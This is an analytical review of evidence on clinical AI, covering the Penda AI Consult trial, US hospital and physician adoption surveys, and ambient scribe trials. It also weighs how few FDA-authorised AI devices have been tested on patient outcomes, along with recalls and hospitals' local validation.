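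The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians also seem to have learned from it, since the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The physicians judged each visit by what the clinician had written, and a tool that prompts people to write more will reduce the number of apparent omissions. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where fuller notes seem most likely to explain the change. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI employees were among the authors.

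#### The randomised trial

A randomised trial followed at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Three of the authors work for Penda, and none is from OpenAI. The team randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer who had used the tool with one patient could not realistically set aside its influence with the next.

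The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by a panel of experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another, 585 of 675 were in the control group.

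The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Results from the first study's follow-up calls were in the same direction. A small benefit is therefore quite possible, but neither study demonstrated one.

A reduction in treatment failure would be very hard to demonstrate, because about 98% of patients in each group had none. Epocrates, a medical reference service, estimates that detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients. The arithmetic supports this estimate, since a trial would need over 70,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. It would need even more if it randomised officers rather than patients.

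The tool improved what officers wrote. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 70% higher when the officer had the tool, as were the odds for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with this result. But officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure (4.7% of the adults assessed, against 5.5% without it), and the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use.

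One reason may be that officers followed too little of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28%. The experts rated 4% of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so officers could not simply have accepted them all.

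Independent reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so even a very small benefit might justify the cost.

Penda's staff appear to have kept using AI Consult. In a Michigan Public report (2026) published a year after the trial ended, a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's illness a few months earlier and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. Her case doesn't establish how often this happens, which the trial was designed to measure.

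### Old models in new reviews

The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the results came out. Penda had chosen it partly for its speed, before GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini were available. All three were out by July 2025, when Korom and colleagues published the first study, and the trial results followed eleven months later.

Reviews lag further behind because they can only include studies that have already appeared. Zhang and colleagues searched for studies in November 2024 and published their review in October 2025. Of their 187 studies, 170 tested OpenAI's ChatGPT models (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o), 58 tested Google's Gemini or its predecessors, such as Bard, and 32 tested Microsoft's Copilot or Bing. Many studies tested more than one of these groups. Ferreira and Rosa published in September 2026, but 68% of their studies date from 2023 to 2025, and 49 of the 78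 used commercial models of the GPT-4 type. The emergency survey includes models as old as GPT-3 and diagnostic systems from 2018.

A review published in 2026 may therefore report the accuracy of models that few people still use. Newer models would probably do better on the same questions, so the older scores are best read as a record of past performance. The counts of studies in real clinics depend less on which models were tested, but they also go out of date. The eye-care and primary-care searches both ended in November 2024, before Penda introduced the second version of AI Consult.

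A better model might not have changed Penda's result, because officers would still have had to act on its warnings. AI Consult can run on any general model, so Penda could replace GPT-4o without rebuilding the tool, but it decided against slower reasoning models because late advice is of little use.

Trial results are also weaker evidence for a tool once its model has been replaced. Mourão and Juliasse recommend that hospitals validate a tool again after any change of model or version, and they warn that a company can change a hosted model without notice. The Penda trial took 14 months from the first patient to publication. A clinic that insists on trial evidence for the exact model it uses will therefore often have to stay with an old one. If it upgrades, it will need to check for itself that the earlier results still apply.

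## The view that AI is already in routine use

People who think AI is already in routine use ask hospitals and doctors what they use instead of relying on the research literature, because a hospital can turn on a vendor's model, or doctors can buy software to draft their notes, without anyone publishing a paper. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), says in the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that "AI has quickly become part of everyday medical practice."

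The best evidence that AI is already in routine use comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of information technology in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026) analysed the 2025 answers of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI of some kind, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI.

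### The hospital survey

The AHA invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, fill in the form. The US government's health IT office has worked with the AHA on the survey since 2008 and has funded it. The analysts study general hospitals not run by the federal government. Of these, 58% replied in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. The analysts give extra weight to the kinds of hospital that reply less often, so that the results describe the whole country.

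On the 2025 form, each responding hospital reported which of three kinds of AI it "currently uses": predictive models based on machine learning, other predictive models, and generative AI. Hospitals answered once for tools built into the electronic health record and once for tools outside it. They could also report that they only planned to use AI, and Richwine and colleagues did not count those hospitals as users.

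A further question asked hospitals which of 16 uses of AI they had. Those with at least one reported 9.4 on average, so few of them can have had only one. The most common was the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which 73% of all hospitals had. Hospitals also used AI to predict which inpatients were likely to get worse (70%), identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up (59%), help read medical images (55%), and help with billing (53%) and scheduling (53%). Some 41% used it to recommend treatments, the use that comes closest to replacing a doctor's judgement.

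| Share of hospitals using | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI built into the record system | 66% | 71% | 57% (new wording) |
| Generative AI built into the record system | – | 31.5% | 61% |
| Predictive AI, built in or separate | – | – | 69% |
| Generative AI, built in or separate | – | – | 77% |
| Any AI | – | – | 81% |

The apparent fall in built-in predictive AI is probably due to a change in the survey's wording. In 2023 and 2024 the question covered "machine learning or other predictive models" that showed their output in the record system or in an app launched from it. In 2025 it covered "types of AI" integrated into the record system, and a hospital with an old statistical score may not think of it as AI. Another difference is that Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. This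 explains little of the fall, since counting those hospitals as non-users lowers the 2024 figure only to about 69%.

Generative AI spread quickly, though not quite as quickly as Richwine and colleagues suggest. They compare their 77% with 32% from the year before, but the earlier figure covers only language models built into the record system. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used such models in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double the 2024 figure and slightly above the 56% that the hospitals' plans implied.

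That is still very fast for a hospital technology. Richwine and colleagues point out that generative AI has spread faster than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when large federal incentives encouraged hospitals to adopt them. The *2026 American Hospital Association Information Technology (IT) Survey* (2026) repeats the questions on AI, so another year of results should follow.

### How AI reaches a hospital

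Whether a hospital uses AI depends heavily on which company supplies its health record software. Epic, the leading vendor, supplies just over half of US hospitals. In 2024, 90% of its hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors' software. Generative AI was also more common in Epic's hospitals, 49% of which used it that year, compared with 16% of those with Oracle's software and 14% of those with Meditech's.

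Belonging to a multi-hospital system matters about as much as having Epic. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in such systems used predictive AI, against 37% of independent ones. The figures were 96% for large hospitals and 59% for small ones. These characteristics overlap, since large hospitals are more likely to belong to a system and to be able to afford Epic. Richwine and colleagues adjusted for this in the 2025 data and still found that hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, and hospitals with Epic 21 points more likely.

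The pattern supports the claim that the research literature is the wrong place to look for routine use. In 2025, 74% of the hospitals with predictive AI had models from their electronic health record vendor, and they had no development work of their own to publish for those models. If hospitals mostly built their own models, the typical user would be a large teaching hospital with a research department, and its staff would probably publish.

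Hospitals get generative AI differently, mostly from vendors, but this also leaves little trace in journals. Of the hospitals that used it, 85% had tools from outside companies and 61% had tools from their electronic health record vendor. Only 29% said they had developed their own, and Richwine and colleagues suspect that most of these hospitals had adapted a commercial model, for example by writing prompts for it.

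Generative tools may also be easier for poorly resourced hospitals to adopt. An AI scribe needs a microphone to capture the conversation, but not the years of well-organised data that a risk model requires. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjustment. The gap for generative AI was 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

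AI is most common in large hospitals, so the share of patients treated in a hospital that has it is probably higher than the share of hospitals that have it. The survey did not cover whether the AI plays any part in a given patient's care.

### What doctors report

A hospital's technology chief may not know what its doctors do on their own phones and laptops, so surveys of doctors are a useful check. The most quoted figure, again 81%, comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). ("Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred name for AI.) In January and early February 2026, the AMA asked 1,692 doctors which of 17 listed uses they currently incorporated into their practice.

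Of the 1,342 who answered that question, 72% chose at least one use, 19% reported none, and 9% were not sure which AI uses their practice offered. The AMA adds the unsure doctors to the users to reach 81%, which it labels "awareness or use" in the detailed results. In its press release, the AMA omits "awareness" and describes all 81% as doctors who use AI. It also says the figure is more than double the 38% recorded in 2023, when doctors could not choose "unsure".

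The share of doctors who named a use is the better measure. It rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, a steep increase even without the extra 9%. The AMA acknowledges that some of the increase may come from doctors learning to recognise AI in software they already had.

Most of these doctors use AI to handle text. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which rose from 13% of doctors in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Doctors also used it to summarise patients' charts (28%) and draft replies to patients' messages (19%). Fewer used it to assist with diagnosis, and that share grew more slowly, from 12% to 17%.

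A hospital survey could miss a change like the jump in research summaries, because a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without any decision by the hospital. This growth also appears to have continued. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, in which more than half of respondents said they used AI every day. Searching the medical literature was again a leading use. Doximity is a company with an interest in the subject, so its figure deserves more caution than the AHA's.

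For scribes, by contrast, reported use was lower among doctors than among hospitals. In the AMA survey, 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Either category could include scribes, but both figures are far below the 73% of hospitals that had a scribe a few months earlier. The populations differ, because many doctors in the AMA survey work in group or solo practices, but the gap still suggests that many hospitals had given scribes to only some of their doctors.

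### Pilots and full deployment

The AHA form did not cover how widely a hospital used each tool, but a survey reported in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) did. It went out in autumn 2024 to the 67 members of the Scottsdale Institute, a group of non-profit US health systems (organisations that may run many hospitals and clinics). Senior technology and medical information officers at 43 of them responded. For each of 37 uses, they said whether their system had done nothing, was developing or piloting a tool, had deployed one in limited areas or had deployed one fully.

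| Use | No activity | Developing or piloting | Limited deployment | Full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection of sepsis | 12% | 21% | 19% | 48% |
| Imaging and radiology | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Risk of deterioration | 9% | 35% | 19% | 37% |
| Medical coding | 17% | 38% | 21% | 24% |
| Ambient scribe | 0% | 40% | 47% | 14% |
| Handling patients' messages | 7% | 42% | 37% | 14% |
| Summaries of clinic charts | 19% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

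The results firmly support the optimists in a few areas. Nine in ten health systems had deployed AI for imaging at least somewhere, and two-thirds had deployed a sepsis warning. Warnings about sepsis and deterioration closely resemble the intensive-care models that reviewers hardly ever find in use, yet nearly half of the health systems had sepsis warnings fully in place.

Full deployment was the most common answer for only two uses, sepsis and patient deterioration. Pilots were more common for the others. For eleven uses, including translation, triage and chart summaries, no health system had reached full deployment. The health systems surveyed were large and interested in technology, so smaller ones had probably made less progress.

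Widely deployed tools were not always rated as successful either. Among systems that had at least begun work on a type of tool, 53% reported a high degree of success with clinical documentation, 38% with risk prediction and 19% (five systems) with diagnosis, which includes imaging. The officers were judging their own projects, and people seldom understate the success of something they are responsible for, so the low scores are more believable than the high one. About a quarter of the systems did not always measure whether staff used the tools.

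The survey is now two years old, and more recent claims go further. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, the market research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 US health systems and found that 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The firm's chief executive concluded that organisations had "moved beyond pilots". That may well be true, but the 75% figure does not establish it, because it would include a system that used one application in one clinic.

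### Ambient scribes

AI scribes have gone from pilot to wide use faster than any other clinical AI tool in these surveys. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Companies were developing scribes before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Poon and colleagues credit generative AI with making them ready for market sooner.

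All 43 health systems surveyed in autumn 2024 were at least developing or piloting an AI scribe, which was true of no other AI use, but only six had fully deployed one. By October 2025, when the American Hospital Association closed its survey, nearly three-quarters of US hospitals were using one. The two surveys covered different groups, so the exact speed of adoption is uncertain.

AI scribes have spread quickly partly because the same product can work in many specialties and the doctor who checks the draft was present at the visit. Hospitals also wanted to reduce the burden on staff, as scribes were expected to do. When Poon and colleagues asked health systems why they were adopting AI, 72% put reducing that burden among their top two reasons, ahead of patient safety and well ahead of money.

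Health systems have often started with a pilot and then widened access. Berg describes a pilot at Sutter Health in which clinicians reported spending less time on notes after hours (*With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients “full attention”*, 2025). Stanford's emergency department introduced an AI scribe in stages over 13 months from February 2025. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues used this rollout to study how the scribe affected documentation time during shifts (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 2026). They note that earlier reports from emergency departments covered short periods in which few doctors used such tools.

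#### The randomised trials

Scribes are also unusual in having been tested in randomised trials in ordinary clinics. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial led by Paul Lukac at UCLA Health. It randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX scribe, use a rival called Nabla, or work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered about 72,000 patient visits.

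Doctors using the AI scribe Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, which gives no such saving for DAX, another AI scribe. Both tools seemed to make the work feel easier. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that scores on a 400-point scale of how demanding doctors found their work fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla. DAX therefore seemed to ease the work at least as much as Nabla, although its effect on time was less convincing.

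*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, reports that the scribes' drafts in a trial that found the same time saving contained clinically significant errors, which doctors had to correct. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it could therefore save more time but leave a worse record.

A second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, tested a scribe made by Abridge. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, it lasted 24 weeks and included 66 clinicians, who started using the scribe at different times in random order so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians were also less exhausted and less detached from other people. Their professional fulfilment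 rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Providence, another large health system, ran a randomised trial of DAX. TechTarget reports that clinicians there spent an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week on documentation outside working hours.

The results on burnout need some caution because doctors always know whether an AI scribe is writing their notes. Those who had hoped for one may report feeling better partly because they got it. UCLA recruited its doctors through department-wide emails and referrals from their managers, which probably favoured doctors who were keen to use a scribe.

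Studies without randomisation tend to show larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six health systems and found that burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the scribe rather than to novelty or the season.

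A much larger comparison points to smaller time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes and 6,770 colleagues at the same institutions who did not. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, thinks the time saved was too small to fully explain the changes in burnout. Scribes may also make the day less tiring, because a doctor who no longer has to type can look at the patient and keep less in mind.

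The combined evidence that AI scribes save time is weaker than the individual trials suggest. The review of cognitive workload found 13 studies of scribes, two of them randomised. Its pooled estimate was a small saving in documentation time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a large saving to a moderate increase. For burnout, the range of likely effects in a new setting also included the possibility of no benefit.

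A hospital can therefore reasonably expect that many of its doctors will like a scribe, but it can be less confident that they will finish work earlier. The AHA had already recorded scribes in 73% of hospitals when the journal *NEJM AI* published the UCLA trial at the end of November 2025.

### What counts as use

The AHA's figures are the strongest part of the case, but they count a hospital where two doctors are trying out an AI scribe the same as one where every doctor relies on one. Everson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of generative AI does not capture how much hospitals use it or for what. The 2025 survey's list of 16 uses shows what hospitals use AI for, but not how much, since a hospital with nine kinds of AI could have each of them in only one department.

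The definition of predictive AI is also broad. It includes models without any machine learning, and the form gives as an example APACHE IV, a statistical formula that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. Few people would think of it as AI. Everson and colleagues separated the two kinds in the 2024 data and found that about 52% of hospitals had machine-learning models in their record system, while another 16% had only other predictive models. If AI is taken to mean machine learning, the figure for that year is therefore close to 52%, not 71%. This problem doesn't affect the figures for generative AI.

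One person answers the survey for each hospital and may not know whether the hospital uses AI. In 2024, 5% of respondents could not say whether their hospital used generative AI. In 2025, 1,712 hospitals ticked at least one predictive use, but 1,605 said they had predictive AI, so at least 107 reported a use without reporting that they had the technology. Some of these hospitals may use generative AI for those tasks, and others may have been unsure what to call their software.

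Hospitals that use AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. The analysts' weights correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but not for this difference in willingness. If none of the hospitals that skipped the 2025 survey used AI, about 43% of all hospitals would still be using it. The true figure is surely much higher, so AI use would not be rare even after allowing for non-response.

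Some of the year-to-year changes are hard to interpret because hospitals in the same system do not make independent decisions. Among for-profit hospitals with predictive AI, the share with self-developed models fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. It is unlikely that so many hospitals separately abandoned their own models within a year. A large chain could have caused the drop by changing its software, or only its survey answer. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the change in where hospitals get their models to decisions by whole systems.

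Much of the recent growth in hospitals' use of AI has been in administrative work. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Over the same year, use for treatment recommendations rose by only two percentage points. Use for predicting inpatients' risks did not grow significantly, but it had little room to grow because 92% of these hospitals were already doing it in 2023.

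All of these surveys are American. Epic's market share and the importance of billing in US hospitals both affect the results, so the percentages are a poor guide to AI use in countries where hospitals buy software and get paid differently.

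## The view that use has run ahead of the evidence

Some researchers worry about AI tools that have reached patients although nobody has measured whether they help. This worry and the Erasmus group's concern about good models that never reach patients can both be justified, because a hospital may ignore hundreds of published models and still buy a product with no evidence that it improves anyone's health.

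The main argument that use has outrun proof comes from a census by Abulibdeh and colleagues, published in August 2026. One of the group, Leo Anthony Celi, works in the MIT laboratory that built MIMIC, the public database behind nearly half of the newer intensive-care models. The group argues that FDA clearance is too little evidence of whether a tool is ready, and that tools should be judged by "demonstrated, durable, and equitable benefit to patients".

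### The census of authorised devices

The team began with the FDA's public list of AI devices and the American College of Radiology's catalogue. After removing duplicates, it had 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It searched the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices, looking for identifiers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. It then searched PubMed, an index of medical journals, for articles that carried those identifiers.

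Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered trial. Twelve had posted results on the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed article. Three (0.2%) had a trial that measured a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that they had not expected the number to be three.

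The team classified each trial by its main outcome. This was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for a health outcome in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure, such as how efficiently staff worked, in three. A trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary outcome would not have counted as patient-centred. Most of the trials were small (25 enrolled 500 people or fewer), and companies sponsored 32 of them.

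| Specialty | Share with a registered trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| Other | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |

The low overall rate is largely due to radiology, which has 78% of the devices and three of the trials. In the other specialties, 31 of 298 devices (10%) had a registered trial. That is still a small share, but the difference suggests that trials are rarest for software that reads or processes scans.

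### How 510(k) clearance allows this

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer only has to show that its device is equivalent to an older one, known as the predicate. For imaging software, the evidence can consist of technical tests and a check against stored scans.

The predicate may itself have reached the market by the same route, so a chain of clearances can grow without anyone ever testing the effect on patients. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, note that about a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance trace back to devices that contained no AI. Of the 691 devices they reviewed, 668 had come through 510(k) and 20 through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only three had gone through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence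 of safety and effectiveness.

Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast this with the rules for drugs, whose makers must run clinical trials before selling them. They also write that implantable devices need proof of clinical impact. This overstates the difference, since some implants also reach the market through 510(k). The census has no comparison group of devices without AI, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show how much of the problem is specific to AI.

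### Trials the census could miss

Three is the number of links the team found, and a device can have a trial without one. The FDA's summary describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it does not cover trials that began later. The team could not get the full text of every summary and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. It ran an automated PubMed search that paired device names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission", but the published counts all start from the 34 devices with registered trials.

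At least one well-known trial, MASAI, seems to be missing from the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women having mammograms to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists, using Transpara, software that has FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite MASAI in their introduction, but their breakdown lists no trials that took place in a single country outside the US, so they did not count it unless they coded it as international. Including it might not have changed the figure of three, because its main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which they might have classed as a substitute for a health outcome.

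The census counted only articles linked to a registered trial, so its figure for published research is much too low as a count of all research on these devices. Lin and colleagues searched two journal databases by device and company name and found peer-reviewed studies for 272 of their 691 devices (39%). The census found 12 among nearly twice as many devices.

The census also has an error in the other direction. Its authors describe the 34 as prospective trials, but they coded four of them as retrospective.

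The census's title, which says only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", therefore claims more than the method can support. The broader conclusion that few devices have been tested this way is safer. Even if the team missed nine outcome trials for every one it found, only 30 devices, or about 2%, would have had one.

### What makers told the FDA

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's decision summaries for devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 and recorded the evidence behind each decision. Nearly half of the summaries (323 of 691) gave no study design. Of the 368 that did, six (1.6%) reported data from a randomised trial. Three of the 691 reported patient outcomes.

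Both teams arrived at three by coincidence. Lin and colleagues counted vital signs as a patient outcome, which would have counted in the census only if they were linked to a clinical event, and they looked at evidence in the FDA's summaries, not at trial registrations. But their separate search of different documents also found very few outcome studies, which is useful support for the census.

The review also shows that makers run more prospective studies than the census suggests. It found summaries mentioning prospective data for 53 devices, while the census, which was larger and more recent, found registered trials for 34. The studies in the summaries may not have measured patients' health, and many makers may not have registered them.

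The summaries left out a lot of basic information. Only 31 devices had any data on the demographic make-up of the people studied, and 60 had a bias assessment, which compares performance between groups such as men and women. Reporting has improved in some ways. Test data were available online for 28% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2% of earlier ones. But the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%, and the share with a peer-reviewed study fell from 44% to 32%, though there has been less time to publish studies of newer devices.

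### Recalls and missing validation

If missing evidence matters, devices with less of it should have more problems after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) is the analysis of 950 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite. It used the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices.

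The researchers then compared devices by the validation reported in their FDA summaries. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

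This is a warning sign, but it does not show that validation prevents recalls. Some AI devices are complete scanners, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a faulty locking mechanism, a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Large public companies make many of the big machines and may be more likely to submit engineering tests than clinical studies. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device was a machine or only software.

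The results also give little support to the demand for prospective trials in particular. Recalled devices that had been validated prospectively, on new patients, averaged 2.0 recalls each. Those validated retrospectively, on existing data, averaged 1.9, and those with neither kind of validation averaged 3.4.

Recalls are a poor measure of whether a tool helps patients. Companies recall products that are faulty, but a product can work as designed without improving anyone's health.

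### How many hospitals check their tools

A hospital can make up for some of the missing evidence by testing a tool on its own patients. In 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models checked them for accuracy using local data and 44% checked them for bias, according to a study in *Health Affairs* that MedTech Dive reported. For 2024, Chang and colleagues report 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for evaluation or monitoring after deployment. Most of the increase between the two years comes from a change in what the analysts counted.

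All of these figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey, which asked hospitals the same question in both years about whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models for accuracy and bias on their own data. The 2024 figures include hospitals that had checked only a few models. The 2023 figures almost certainly include only those that had checked all or most, because *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used that stricter measure on the same survey and found 62.6% for accuracy and 45% for bias. Chang and colleagues give both measures for both years, which allows a fair comparison.

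| Hospitals with predictive AI that had checked | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models after deployment | – | 79% |
| All or most models after deployment | – | 58% |

The share of hospitals that checked any models hardly changed, but the hospitals that did so checked more of their models. (The survey did not include the question about checks after deployment until 2024.) Between 3% and 5% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models. More said they did not know, including 15% when asked about accuracy and 21% when asked about bias.

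Independent hospitals have fallen further behind those in larger systems in checking their models for accuracy. In 2024, 41% had checked all or most of their models, slightly fewer than the year before, while the share in larger systems rose from 66% to 76%. Hospitals that build their own models are also more likely to check them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Paige Nong, who led the *Health Affairs* study, says poorly funded hospitals buy their models ready-made, often from a company that designed them for a different patient population. These hospitals are therefore the least likely to test a model locally, even though they have the most need to.

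For-profit hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias in both years, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. Here too, a large chain probably gave one answer for many hospitals.

The survey also set no standard for what counts as an evaluation. A hospital could report one after testing a vendor's model once on a few hundred old records. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not know of any US health system that could do the validation needed. About four in five hospitals reported some local evaluation that year, so Califf evidently had a more demanding test in mind.

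At Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres, a committee vets each new AI product and a data team then validates it before anyone can use it, Sanford's David Newman told Axios. He said this took a great deal of work and still relied on outside studies, and that 22 emails from AI companies had arrived in one day.

#### Where hospitals run their tests

A more recent survey suggests that many health systems test AI tools without a dedicated environment for doing so. The health system UPMC's Center for Connected Medicine and the research firm KLAS surveyed health system leaders for a report published in August 2026. According to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), about 92% of the organisations evaluated outside companies' AI tools before deploying them, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for the tests. Such an environment might be a copy of the hospital's live system,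 where staff can run a tool on realistic data without affecting anyone's care.

Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports a sample of only 27 health systems, 93% of which had deployed AI from outside companies. That would be 25 systems, which matches the 25 executives in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. If the percentages for testing refer to those 25, then 23 tested their tools and 11 had a dedicated place to do so.

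The tests ranged from formal test cases, which a vendor and the hospital worked through together, to small pilots. A hospital that relies on a pilot alone is trying an unchecked tool on real patients. UPMC has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes Ahavi, its own platform for testing AI. The finding is still plausible, since a separate copy of a hospital's data is expensive to build and maintain.

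### Which devices need an outcome trial

The obvious reply to Abulibdeh and colleagues is that many of these devices do not need a trial of their effect on patients' health. The FDA's list includes software that measures the volume of parts of the brain and scanners that use AI to sharpen images. A radiologist needs to know that the measurement is right, and there are much cheaper ways to check that than a trial that follows patients for years to see whether fewer of them die.

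A diagnostic tool may not need its own outcome trial if doctors already know that treating the disease works. For example, laser treatment can save the sight of people with diabetic eye disease. So if a study showed that software detects the disease accurately and that the patients it identifies get treated, that would be good evidence of benefit.

The census cannot show how many devices fall into this low-risk group, because it did not systematically record each device's risk class, how independently it works or how closely a doctor supervises it. So 1,354 is not the number of devices that lack a trial they should have had, and nobody has published that number.

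This reply has limits, because software that ranks scans for a doctor to read, or flags patients as unlikely to have a disease, can delay treatment when it is wrong. Its benefit also depends on how staff respond, which can't be measured by testing it on stored images. Nong's group also warns against assuming that administrative tools are safe. According to MedTech Dive, the group pointed to studies in which most patients were uncomfortable with models that predict missed appointments or unpaid bills.

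Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on varied past data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes with at least 2,000 people afterwards. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 331 authorisations in 2025, so if every device had to complete the last stage, that year's devices would need at least 662,000 participants. About two-thirds of the 740 manufacturers have only one authorised device, and many of them would struggle to pay for such a trial.

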